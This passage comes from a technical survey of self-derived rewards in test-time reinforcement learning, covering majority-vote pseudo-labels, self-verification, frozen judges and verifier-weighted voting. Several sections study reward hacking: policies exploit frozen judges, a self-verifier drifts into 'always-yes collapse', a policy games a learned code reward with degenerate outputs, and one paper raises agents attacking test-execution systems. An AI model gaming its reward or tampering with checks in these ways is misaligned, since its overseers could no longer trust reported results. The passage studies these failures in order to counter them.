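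Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to strong minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested answer has won. It slowed the loss of right answers, cutting the share of degraded MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B from 60.2% to 28.0%, but the share of newly learned problems stayed under 1%.

All these methods can reduce errors that vary with the sample, the wording or the moment in training, but not errors that persist across all of them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls the bias of the population majority "generally unidentifiable without external supervision", and therefore addresses only the noise from finite samples. Its method makes smaller updates when a vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30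 settings.

A reward rule that uses only the model's output can't detect the bias. Suppose a model produces the same pattern of answers and confidence on two questions, but the majority is right on one and wrong on the other. The rule must treat both questions alike, so it either rewards the wrong majority or withholds the reward from the right one. Training on other questions may happen to correct the mistake, but to tell the two questions apart, the trainer needs evidence that differs between them, such as the program outputs that Liao and colleagues use to weight votes.

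## What makes a signal independent of the model

The argument for outside evidence is that a self-derived reward depends on the prompt, the rollouts and the model's probabilities, but not on the true answer. If we changed the answer key and left the model alone, the rewards, the gradient and the updated model would all stay the same. On the clock question, a reward that pushes the model towards 22 would push it just as hard if 22 were wrong. A self-derived reward can therefore favour the true answer only where the model's preferences already do.

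How often agreed answers are correct depends on the questions, and the model's output doesn't reveal it. High agreement was a good sign of correctness on the financial questions but not for Llama-3-8B on GPQA, and seeing that difference required an answer key. Self-derived rewards can still help by sharpening preferences that are already correct, but they add no information about which preferences are correct.

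### Checking can be easier than solving

One objection is that a model can produce more than votes and probabilities. The answer to a mathematical question follows from the question itself, so a model could in principle learn more by computing further, and it may be better at checking answers than at finding them. For example, a Countdown puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. If the numbers are 3, 3, 8 and 8 and the target is 24, finding 8/(3 − 8/3) can take a long search, but checking it takes three steps: 8/3 is 2⅔, 3 minus 2⅔ is ⅓, and 8 divided by ⅓ is 24.

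This difference in difficulty is called the *generation-verification gap*. He et al. give other examples. An antiderivative can be hard to find but easy to test numerically at a few points. Lean may need only seconds to check a proof that took a mathematician years to discover.

If a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, its own checks can favour an answer that loses the vote. Suppose the reward for answer $a$ is $t_a$, the share of the model's checks that accept it. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy, one full round multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{t_a/\beta}$ before rescaling. Suppose also that $\beta = 1$, the wrong majority answer has probability 0.5 and the right answer has 0.3. If the checks accept the right answer 90% of the time and the wrong one 20%, the odds of right against wrong roughly double each round ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$), so the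 right answer leads after one round. If the checks instead accept the wrong answer 95% of the time and the right one still 90%, those odds fall every round.

Self-checking helps only when the checks don't repeat the mistakes in the solutions. For example, if a model's solution assumes that clock hands meet once an hour, its check may accept the wrong answer of 24 meetings a day because it makes the same assumption.

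He et al. tested self-verification by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems, with 1,000 others for validation. Each model wrote an expression, then answered True or False to a second prompt about whether the expression used the right numbers and reached the target. That answer was the training reward. An ordinary program also evaluated the expressions, to measure accuracy and to supply the reward in a comparison run. The self-verification reward often differed from the program's verdict, so the program can't have set the reward in every run, although one sentence in the paper could suggest that it did.

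Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification as the reward than with average log-probability. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the verifier, and take the recovery as a sign that the policy was really learning to solve the problems. Reward accuracy above 50% is weak evidence for that, because if the verifier always answered True, reward accuracy would equal the policy's accuracy. The rise in true accuracy is better evidence. If every verdict had been True, all the rewards in each group would have been equal and GRPO would have had no training signal.

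The effect of the checks also depended on the model and the prompt's wording. The 1.7B base model improved with only the stricter of two verification prompts, which told it not to look for its own solution. The instruction-trained version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%.

These results show that a model can learn something from its own judgment. But Countdown is close to a best case, since each check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. And because the policy does the checking, training can change how it checks.

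### Two conditions for an external signal

A signal is external only if it can contradict the vote and training the policy can't change it. Shafayat and colleagues used stored majority answers from the base model as fixed labels, which stay the same during training but can't contradict the original vote. The Countdown verdicts can contradict the vote, but they change with the policy.

We can see why it matters that the signal stays fixed by writing out the gradient when the policy's own weights $\theta$ also compute the reward:

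$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already gives, without improving them. GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers, so it leaves out the second term. But each update still changes the weights that compute the score, so the scores can drift.

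The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* observes that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. The table lists five common signals from least to most independent.

| Signal | Can it contradict the vote? | Can training change it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sharing the policy's weights | Yes, if the model checks better than it solves | Yes | It can become more lenient |
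| Frozen judge | Yes | No | The policy can learn to exploit its mistakes |
| True labels | Yes | No | Some keys are wrong, and most prompts have none |
| Executed code | Yes | No, if the policy can't alter the tests or the machine that runs them | Tests can miss faults |
| Proof checker | Yes | No | The formal statement may not match the question |

Program execution and proof checking are the most useful where no answer key exists. Program outputs can reweight a vote among the model's answers, and a trainer can withhold reward for the majority answer until a proof passes. He et al. argue that such checks stay equally reliable as the model improves, since a compiler doesn't get worse when the programs get better. This is true of compilers, but a better model may also find more of the gaps in a set of tests.

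*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) points out that executing code moves trust to the system that runs it, which an agent could attack. That system therefore also needs protection. In the paper's experiments, the misleading programs fooled the judges, but none attacked the test system.

Outside evidence must also apply to individual answers. When Reddy M and Karmakar used test results to recalibrate a language model's scores for code, the average error on other problems fell by 30%. But the recalibration kept the scores in the same order, so it couldn't change which program ranked first. Similarly, true labels might show that answers with 5/8 agreement are right only 40% of the time. We would then correct our confidence in 24, but 24 would still win the vote.

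### A verifier that learns to approve everything

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy grades its own work on tasks with several requirements. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the response avoids a forbidden word. The reward is the share of questions that the verifier answers yes.

Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, started at 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. When it served as its own verifier during training, with no safeguards, its score fell to 55.1% by step 400.

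Dash and colleagues call the failure *always-yes collapse* and give two causes. The verifier has the same biases as the policy, so it tends to be overconfident about the responses the policy produces most readily. They also share weights, so an update can raise the reward by making the verifier more permissive. In the extreme case, the verifier accepts every item in every response, so the rewards are all equal and can't improve the policy. The fall in the IFEval score fits this explanation, but it doesn't show how often the verifier answered yes.

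Keeping the verifier fixed solves only part of the problem. With a frozen copy of the initial model as verifier, IFEval was 73.8% after 200 steps, so training neither helped nor hurt. With the same checklists and a stronger outside model, GPT-OSS-20B, as verifier, it reached 82.4%. The frozen copy couldn't become more lenient, but apparently it also couldn't tell good responses from bad ones well enough to improve the policy. Whether a model can check answers better than it can produce them depends on the task and the model, and Command R7B seems to have had little such advantage here.

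The remedy in *Soft-SVeRL* has three parts:

- The verifier judges each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- The model also trains as a verifier, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. A recent response counts as passing an item if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes, and as failing it if at most 37.5% are. Items in between supply no label.
- A penalty lowers the rate of yes verdicts on responses that failed the checklist as a whole, for items where at least one verdict was yes.

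With known labels, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, the IFEval score rose to 74.8% after 100 steps. It reached 75.6% with a weaker penalty, 76.3% with the recent responses added, and 77.0% with eight verdicts per item. A penalty that is too strong can make the verifier reject good work.

The gain of 3.1 points is modest, and 100 steps are too few to show that the remedy would have prevented the decline seen over 400. The labels on recent responses come from the model's own votes, so they can repeat its errors. All of these runs also used examples with known labels, which Dash and colleagues acknowledge the method needs as an anchor. The stabilised self-verifier is therefore partly grounded in outside evidence.

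### Frozen and shared judges in image generation

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the effects of a changing judge from those of a fixed but mistaken one. They used Scale-RAE, a model that both generates and interprets images. They asked the model whether each image matched its prompt and used the strength of its "Yes" as the reward. The judge either shared the weights that training updated or used a frozen copy of the original weights. The two versions were otherwise the same, and they ran each with five random seeds.

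In both versions, the model's own reward rose while the images got worse. Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for, fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and 7.6 with the frozen one. The images stayed varied and coherent but drifted from the prompt, and in one case a white truck became a van.

Chen and Pan also had each judge rank 300 fixed pairs of good and bad images. The shared judge's AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.630, so training had made it worse at telling good images from bad, even though no gradient passed through the reward. The frozen judge's AUROC necessarily stayed at 0.812. But most of the drop in GenEval score also occurred with the frozen judge, because the policy learned to produce images that the judge wrongly approved.

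A frozen judge also becomes less useful as the policy changes. At first its ranking of new images had a correlation of 0.76 with that of a panel of three separate models trained on human preferences, but this fell to 0.18 by the end of training. Updating the judge on current images helped only briefly when the judge supplied its own labels. Over successive updates, the best correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

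To repair the loop, Chen and Pan let the judge change with the policy for 250 steps, then froze it. The outside panel then scored about one in 16 images, and its scores replaced the model's own. The full method sends the panel the images that the current judge overrates most compared with the frozen one. It also uses the panel's scores to correct the scores of the remaining images, and has the frozen judge score each image at several levels of added noise.

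| Source of reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 |
| Locked judge | None | 44.9 |
| Locked judge and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 |
| Panel alone | All | 51.5 |
| Separate vision-language model alone | All | 56.0 |

Adding sparse outside scores turned a loss into a gain, and the other parts of the method added nearly six points. Results were similar on a second image generator, Show-o2, where the locked judge lowered the GenEval score from 73.0 to 69.4 and the full method raised it to 79.2.

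A judge with separate weights is harder to corrupt, but it can still be wrong. The panel did worse when it scored every image than when it scored one in 16. It consists of frozen learned judges, so the policy can exploit it too, and it measures general human preference rather than the exact match to the prompt that GenEval tests.

### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty seems like a simpler safeguard, since it keeps the policy close to a model that hasn't yet learned to exploit the judge. But the penalty depends on how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the move is an improvement. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the optimal policy satisfies

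$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

Doubling $\beta$ halves the effect of every difference in reward on the policy, whether $y_1$ scores higher because it is better or because the judge made a mistake.

In the image experiments, the images that exploited the judge were not unusual for the original model. On a scale where 5% of the original model's images scored above 0.414, they scored 0.345 with the frozen judge and 0.378 with the shared one, so the policy could exploit the judge without moving far from its starting point. When Chen and Pan tuned the KL penalty to allow the same rise in self-reward as the sparse outside scores did, the panel's rating still fell by about three times the drop they would tolerate. Stronger penalties suppressed learning. In the language-model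 experiments of He and colleagues, a KL penalty delayed collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps.

### Refitting a learned reward on executed code

Running code can provide the outside evidence even if only a small share of the responses is run. Reddy M and Karmakar trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with unit tests, and compared four rewards. One was a simple learned formula that predicted test results from surface features and the structure of the code. They fitted it to 1,600 programs they had run, then froze it.

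A second run started with the same formula but refitted it every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the recent programs. A third refitted the formula on the same schedule, but with labels from a language-model judge that didn't run the code. The fourth used test results directly as the reward. In all four runs, Reddy M and Karmakar also executed every program to measure its true reward.

| Reward used in training | Final training reward | Highest executed reward | Final executed reward |
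|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen formula | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| Refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.460 |

The frozen formula's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615 while the executed reward collapsed. By the end, the policy was writing degenerate responses of about 17 tokens. Refitting the formula on test results kept responses at around 44 tokens and reached 86% of full testing's final executed reward, with about a tenth as many test runs.

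The frozen formula's first 1,600 labels came from executed programs, but the policy then began writing programs unlike those, and the formula's predictions for them were wrong. Refitting on the judge's labels helped, but less than refitting on new labels from execution, because the judge's labels differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The table covers one random seed and a small model, and Reddy M and Karmakar deliberately chose a weak formula to make it easy to exploit. Executed reward also fell from 0.687 to 0.460 in the run that used test results directly, which had no learned reward to exploit. Some of the decline in the other runs may therefore come from noise or unstable training. Comparing final values is fairer than comparing each run's fall from its peak, and the frozen formula's final value is still far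 behind.

Reddy M and Karmakar had also hoped to use the formula's error on freshly tested programs to detect when the policy was exploiting the formula. Across 15 refits, that error correlated only 0.06 with the gap between learned and executed reward. Regular refitting reduced the exploitation, but the measured error would have been a poor guide to when more testing was needed.

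## How partial verifier scores can overturn a wrong majority

Executing code can change which answer wins a vote even when it doesn't establish which answer is right. In T3RL, the tool-verification method of Liao and colleagues, a second language model, the verifier, writes a short Python program for each rollout. The rollout passes if the program's output equals the rollout's final answer. Each passing rollout counts as several votes ($\omega$), and every other rollout counts as one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and training then continues as it does with plain majority votes.

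The verifier's prompt tells it not to trust the rollout's reasoning and, where possible, to recompute the answer from the question. A program that only repeated the rollout's calculation would also repeat its mistakes.

In the earlier example, one of the five rollouts for 24 passed, and so did both rollouts for 22. If a passing rollout counts as five votes and a failing one counts as one, 24 gets 4 + 5 = 9 votes and 22 gets 10. The pseudo-label is then 22, even though a rollout with the wrong answer passed and that answer had more than twice as many rollouts.

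### When the right answer wins

Suppose an answer has $n$ votes and $k$ of those rollouts pass. Its weighted total is $(n - k) + \omega k$, or $n + (\omega - 1)k$. With $R$ for the right answer and $W$ for the leading wrong one, the right answer beats the wrong one when

$$(\omega - 1)(k_R - k_W) > n_W - n_R$$

The left side is the correct answer's lead in passes, multiplied by the extra weight of a pass. The right side is the wrong answer's lead in votes. If the wrong answer has 30 votes and three passes, and the correct answer has 18 votes and nine passes, the condition is $6(\omega - 1) > 12$, so $\omega$ must exceed 3.

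The table shows the weighted totals for this question (A) and another (B). On B, the right answer has 34 votes but only one pass, while a wrong answer has 10 votes and two passes.

| Weight of a pass | A: wrong (30 votes, 3 passes) | A: right (18 votes, 9 passes) | B: wrong (10 votes, 2 passes) | B: right (34 votes, 1 pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain vote) | 30 | 18 | 10 | 34 |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 12 | 35 |
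| 3 | 36 | 36 | 14 | 36 |
| 5 | 42 | 54 | 18 | 38 |
| 10 | 57 | 99 | 28 | 43 |
| Count passes only | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows hard filtering, which discards every rollout that fails its check. It corrects the answer to question A but gets question B wrong, because one extra pass outweighs a lead of 24 votes. Any $\omega$ above 25 would produce the same error. At $\omega = 5$, the wrong answer would need at least seven more passes than the right one to overcome that lead.

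The checks choose the label, but they don't set each rollout's reward directly. On question A with $\omega = 5$, all 18 right rollouts receive a reward of 1, including the nine that failed their checks. All 30 wrong ones receive 0, including the three that passed. If these 48 rollouts are the whole group, every reward is correct. If the trainer had rewarded each rollout for passing its own check, only 36 rewards would have been correct, and with a plain vote none would have been. Changing the label also reverses the GRPO update, moving the advantage from −1.29 to +1.29 for right rollouts and from +0.77 to −0.77 for wrong ones.

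T3RL leaves some evidence unused. If a rollout answers 24 and the program for it prints 22, the rollout loses its extra weight, but the output doesn't count as a vote for 22.

### How much a pass is worth

Liao and colleagues also measured how often the verifier's verdicts were right. In one measurement, its accuracy was 73.2%. Its *precision*, the share of passing rollouts that were correct, was 39.4%, so about six in ten passing rollouts were wrong. Its *recall*, the share of correct rollouts that passed, was 51.5%.

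To see why it can still help, we need to know how often wrong rollouts pass. Let $\pi$ be the share of all rollouts that are right. The right rollouts that pass make up $0.515\pi$ of the total, and those that fail make up $0.485\pi$. For a precision of 39.4%, the wrong rollouts that pass must make up

$$0.515\pi \times \frac{0.606}{0.394} = 0.792\pi$$

The verifier's errors are the right rollouts that fail and the wrong ones that pass. Together they are 26.8% of the total, so $(0.485 + 0.792)\pi = 0.268$ and $\pi = 0.21$. The remaining 79% of rollouts are wrong, and the share of them that pass is $0.792 \times 0.21 / 0.79$, which is also 0.21. Dividing the two pass rates gives the *likelihood ratio* of a pass:

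$$\frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{0.515}{0.21} \approx 2.4$$

A right rollout is about 2.4 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. A pass therefore raises the chance that a rollout is right from 21% to 39%, which is still below one half. Precision is low mainly because right rollouts are rare. The likelihood ratio of 2.4 isn't very sensitive to the precision, since a precision of only 25% would give 2.2.

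Accuracy is a poor measure here too. A verifier that marked every rollout as incorrect would have been right 79% of the time, which is better than 73.2%, but it would never have changed a vote.

The vote doesn't require a passing rollout to be probably right. It only requires passes to favour the right answer over the wrong one by enough to make up the difference in votes. If right and wrong rollouts pass at these average rates, the right answer wins on average when

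$$\frac{n_W}{n_R} < \frac{1 + 0.515(\omega - 1)}{1 + 0.21(\omega - 1)}$$

With $\omega = 2$, the wrong answer can have up to 1.25 times as many votes as the right one and still lose. This limit rises to 1.66 times for $\omega = 5$ and 1.95 times for $\omega = 10$, but it never exceeds the likelihood ratio of about 2.4, however large $\omega$ is. This verifier can therefore correct narrow wrong majorities but usually not large ones.

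For example, suppose a wrong answer leads by 25 votes to 20 and $\omega = 5$. The right answer then needs at least two more passes than the wrong one to become the label. If the checks are independent, this happens about 88% of the time. If the right answer leads by 25 to 20 instead, the wrong answer becomes the label well under 1% of the time. A verifier whose passes are mostly wrong can thus correct many narrow wrong majorities while overturning very few correct ones.

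These figures are optimistic because checks on the same question are not independent. One model writes all the programs, and it may code one question easily and misread another. If it misreads a question the same way the majority did, its programs will pass the wrong answer. Average pass rates hide these differences between questions. On question B, a recall of 51.5% would give about 17 passes for the 34 right rollouts, so getting only one suggests that the verifier couldn't handle that question at all.

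### Training on weighted votes

Liao and colleagues trained five models with one to four billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. T3RL was more accurate than plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. The table gives the percent accuracy after training with plain voting, followed by the accuracy after training with T3RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
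| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Most of these gains would be weak evidence on their own. The 1.6-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was more than three points for both methods. The largest gain, five points on AIME, amounts to one and a half problems out of 30. T3RL won all 15 comparisons, which is stronger evidence. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of this would be about one in 33,000. Liao and colleagues used the original published scores for plain voting where they could, so differences in setup may have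 affected some comparisons.

They conclude that harder problems benefit more, which is true of relative gains. On MATH-500, the relative improvement for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rises from 0.2% at the easiest level to 4.3% at the hardest. In percentage points, however, the gain levels off: it is 0.2 at the two easiest levels and between 2.0 and 2.3 at the other three. The two weakest models on AIME also gained less than a point on that benchmark, their smallest gain on any. If a model almost never produces the right answer, the verifier has few correct rollouts to pass.

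Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was most accurate with a weight of $\omega = 5$. Weights of 2 and 10 gave lower accuracy, as did hard filtering. This fits the calculations above, since a small weight corrects few wrong majorities and a very large one lets a few answers that the verifier wrongly passes decide the label. Comparing weights this way requires knowing the true answers. The main results for this model use $\omega = 5$, so if Liao and colleagues chose that weight because of those results, the reported gain is slightly too high.

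In some settings, filtering out candidates may work better than giving them a softer weight. In *T1*, a method for choosing among answers at test time, tools first filter the candidates and a small language model then judges the rest. The tools handle tasks that small models do badly, such as numerical calculation and fact-checking. With T1, a Llama model with one billion parameters outperformed one with eight billion on MATH. Filtering is reasonable if the tool rarely rejects right answers, but the verifier measured above would reject almost half of the right answers.

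### Where the improvement comes from

T3RL adds both a second model's judgment and the execution of code, and Liao and colleagues tested how much each contributes. On AIME, they used a verifier that judged the rollouts without running any code:

| How rollouts earn extra votes | Verifier with 1.5 billion parameters | Verifier with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra votes (plain voting) | 15.8% | 15.8% |
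| Verifier's judgment alone | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Verifier and executed code | 20.8% | 21.7% |

Judgment alone accounted for half the improvement with the small verifier, which is the same size as the policy, and about 70% with the larger one. So code execution helps, but these experiments don't support crediting it with the whole gain. With either verifier, running code added less than the 3.3 points that a single AIME problem is worth.

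When Liao and colleagues let the policy itself call the code interpreter while solving the problem, then used ordinary majority voting on the results, it did worse than voting without tools. They attribute this to mistakes in using the tool mixing with mistakes in reasoning, with voting then reinforcing both. In T3RL the policy never learns to write code, so a badly written program makes a rollout lose its extra votes but doesn't become part of the behaviour that training rewards.

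Checking each rollout also reduced the number of rollouts needed. On AIME, T3RL with 16 rollouts did better than plain voting with 64, and using more than 32 brought no further gain. A rollout can have up to 2,560 tokens and a verifier's program up to 1,024, so the maximum is about 57,000 tokens for 16 checked rollouts and 164,000 for 64 unchecked ones. Peak accuracy on AIME varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points instead of 2.6.

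However, the verifier must be able to program. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with half a billion parameters to train a policy of the same size, average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting. The verifier often didn't follow its instructions and wrote a program that just printed the rollout's answer. In other cases, the program didn't run.

The flip condition shows why such a verifier doesn't help. If every program prints the rollout's own answer, every rollout passes, all the votes grow by the same factor, and the result doesn't change. If right and wrong rollouts pass equally often but not always, the votes still grow by the same factor on average, but chance differences in the number of passes add noise. This noise can make labels worse even if the verifier doesn't favour any particular mistake.

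The method can also be applied outside arithmetic. For knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, Liao and colleagues had the verifier translate the puzzle into formal logic. They replaced the Python interpreter with Z3, a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true together. Any domain needs a similar translation step, and the tool can only check what the translation expresses.

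### Combining agreement with a graded score

The simplest verifier score is a pass flag, which is either 0 or 1. Rubric grades and the share of an answer's rollouts that pass can fall in between, and there are several ways to combine such a score with agreement. Suppose that 90 of 100 rollouts give a wrong answer and 18 of those pass, while the other ten give the right answer and nine of those pass. The wrong answer then has an agreement $a$ of 0.9 and a score $s$ of 0.2, and the right answer has an agreement of 0.1 and a score of 0.9.

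| Rule | Wrong answer | Right answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + s$ | 1.10 | 1.00 | Wrong |
| $a \cdot s$ | 0.18 | 0.09 | Wrong |
| T3RL with $\omega = 5$: $a(1 + 4s)$ | 1.62 | 0.46 | Wrong |
| $a \cdot s^2$ | 0.036 | 0.081 | Right |

The third rule is equivalent to the weighted vote, because an answer's weighted total divided by the total number of rollouts is $a(1 + (\omega - 1)s)$. As $\omega$ grows, the 1 matters less and the rule approaches the product $a \cdot s$, which is the answer's number of passes divided by the total number of rollouts. Here the wrong answer has more passes, so T3RL would choose it at any weight, even though only 20% of that answer's rollouts pass, compared with 90% for the right answer.

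To give the score more influence, we can raise it to a power $\alpha$ and choose the answer with the highest $a \cdot s^\alpha$. If the wrong answer has more agreement and the right answer a higher score, the right answer wins when

$$\alpha > \frac{\ln(a_W / a_R)}{\ln(s_R / s_W)}$$

In the example, this is $\ln 9 / \ln 4.5$, or about 1.46. A weighted sum can also favour the right answer if the score has more than 53% of the weight.

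The sum and the product differ most when a score is zero, because an answer with full agreement can then win under the sum but never under the product. The product makes sense if a failure is conclusive, as when a program gives the wrong output on a sound test. If the verifier often rejects right answers, a score of zero shouldn't rule an answer out.

None of these rules follows from the laws of probability alone. If $s$ were a reliable probability that an answer is right, with the votes already taken into account, we would choose the answer with the highest $s$ and ignore agreement. Combining the score with agreement makes sense because a verifier's score usually leaves out the votes and contains errors. The best $\alpha$ depends on how reliable the verifier is compared with the vote.

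A large $\alpha$ is risky for rare answers, because their scores come from few checks. Suppose the right answer has 60 of 100 votes and half of its rollouts pass. A wrong answer with one vote and one lucky pass has a score of 1, so it wins if $\alpha$ is above 5.9. *Smoothing* reduces this risk by pulling scores based on few checks towards a middle value. If we add two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures to each answer, the wrong answer's score drops from 1 to 3/5, while the right answer's stays at 1/2. The wrong answer then wins only if $\alpha$ is above 22.

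### Smoothed scores in RISE

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of smoothing to combine a model's votes with its own judgments. Their training method, RISE, uses true answers to teach the model both to solve problems and to check its solutions. The model first writes solutions, which an answer-matching program scores. It then receives a problem with one of its own solutions and earns a reward if it correctly predicts the program's score. At test time, the model judges its own solutions, so it doesn't need an answer key.

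Liu and colleagues multiply an answer's frequency by its smoothed average score. For an answer with $n$ votes, $k$ of which the model judges to be right, the rule is

$$n \times \frac{k + 2}{n + 4}$$

Their printed formula averages over all solutions, which would multiply every answer's votes by the same number and leave the winner the same. But the text describes a separate average for each answer, which is the version used here.

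With eight solutions, the rule can overturn a majority. If five solutions give a wrong answer and the model rejects them all, that answer scores 1.11. If the other three give the right answer and the model accepts them all, it scores 2.14. With four solutions, the rule can only break ties, because an answer with one vote scores at most 0.6 and an answer with two votes scores at least 0.67.

With four solutions per problem, the rule raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks above plain majority voting by 0.2 points for the three-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the seven-billion-parameter model. By the formula, these gains must come from problems where two or more answers tied for the most votes, so they are not evidence that the rule corrects wrong majorities. Breaking ties well is still useful, because ties are common on hard problems, where all four answers may differ.

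Training the model to check its work improved its checking much more than its problem solving. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 69.2% accuracy on verification, compared with 46.6% after the same training without the checking task. Its average problem-solving accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 41.7%.

High verification accuracy can again be misleading. The smallest RISE model correctly judged 85.0% of its AIME solutions while solving only 2.9% of the problems. If all its solutions had been in the required format, it could have reached about 97% by calling them all wrong. To know how much the judgments could improve a vote, we would need the rates at which the model accepts right and wrong solutions, as in the likelihood-ratio calculation.

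### Using scores while the model is still writing

No weighting rule can select an answer that doesn't appear in any rollout. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, therefore use a verifier's scores during generation as well. They don't train the policy. Their method tries to sample responses from a new distribution,

$$P_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, V(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

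where $V$, between 0 and 1, is a learned verifier's estimate that the response is correct. An answer's share under this distribution is proportional to its original share multiplied by the average of $V^\alpha$ over the responses that give it. If all those responses have the same score $s$, this is $a \cdot s^\alpha$, the power rule from before. If every score is 0 or 1, as with pass flags, raising it to a power has no effect. The exponent matters only when individual responses have graded scores, or when we apply it to an answer's pooled pass rate.

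With $\alpha = 1$ and an accurate verifier, the new distribution is the one we get by sampling from the model and keeping only correct responses. A larger $\alpha$ gives the verifier more influence.

The method builds each response one reasoning step at a time and uses two scores. $V$ estimates whether the next step is correct, and $\hat{Q}$ estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer from there. The method needs $\hat{Q}$ because a correct step may not help solve the problem. On one problem about a number sequence, a search guided only by $V$ kept writing out further terms. Each step was correct and scored almost 1, but the search never began the argument that solves the problem.

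At each step, the model proposes a continuation, and the method accepts it with probability $w = (V\hat{Q})^\alpha$. After five rejections in a row, the method picks one of the five proposals with probability proportional to $w/(1 - w)$. It generates five complete responses this way and takes an ordinary majority vote.

One geometry problem shows the advantage of guiding each step over reweighting finished responses. A hexagon inscribed in a circle has four sides of length 6 and two of unknown length. In an ordinary response, the model assumed that the four equal sides span half the circle. The verifier scored this step 0.18, but all the finished responses were wrong, so no reweighting could have found the right answer. With guidance at each step, the model took the two unknown sides into account and got the right length, 14/5.

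### What the error bounds guarantee

Rejecting steps until one is accepted gives exactly the intended distribution. The only error comes from stopping after a limited number of proposals $C$. If the average chance of acceptance is $Z$, all $C$ proposals fail with probability $(1 - Z)^C$. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the actual and intended distributions of the next step (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) satisfies

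$$d_{\text{TV}} \le B\,\frac{(1 - Z)^C}{C}$$

where $B$ doesn't depend on $C$. The error therefore shrinks quickly as the method allows more proposals.

With the five proposals used in the experiments, the guarantee is weak, so the case for the method has to depend on its measured accuracy. Fadeeva and colleagues call the fallback relatively infrequent, but on average all five proposals failed at 46% of steps with $\alpha = 1$ and at 71% with $\alpha = 20$. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, they failed at 81% of steps with $\alpha = 10$.

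The theorem also measures distance from the distribution that the verifier favours, which may itself be wrong. A second bound covers the verifier's mistakes. If the logarithm of its score for a response is never off by more than $\delta$, then

$$d_{\text{TV}} \le \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\delta}{2}\right)$$

If the scores are off by about 10% ($\delta = 0.1$), the distribution can be off by up to 0.05 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.46 with $\alpha = 10$ and 0.76 with $\alpha = 20$. These are worst cases, but a larger exponent magnifies the verifier's mistakes along with its useful evidence.

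### Accuracy with a learned verifier

Fadeeva and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a seven-billion-parameter verifier on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic. In the table, weighted voting multiplies each vote by the verifier's score for the whole response, while beam search repeatedly keeps the partial responses with the highest scores. The table reports computation in trillions of operations for one MATH problem.

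| Method | Average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 47.9% | 2 |
| Plain vote, 25 responses | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 responses | 59.4% | 253 |
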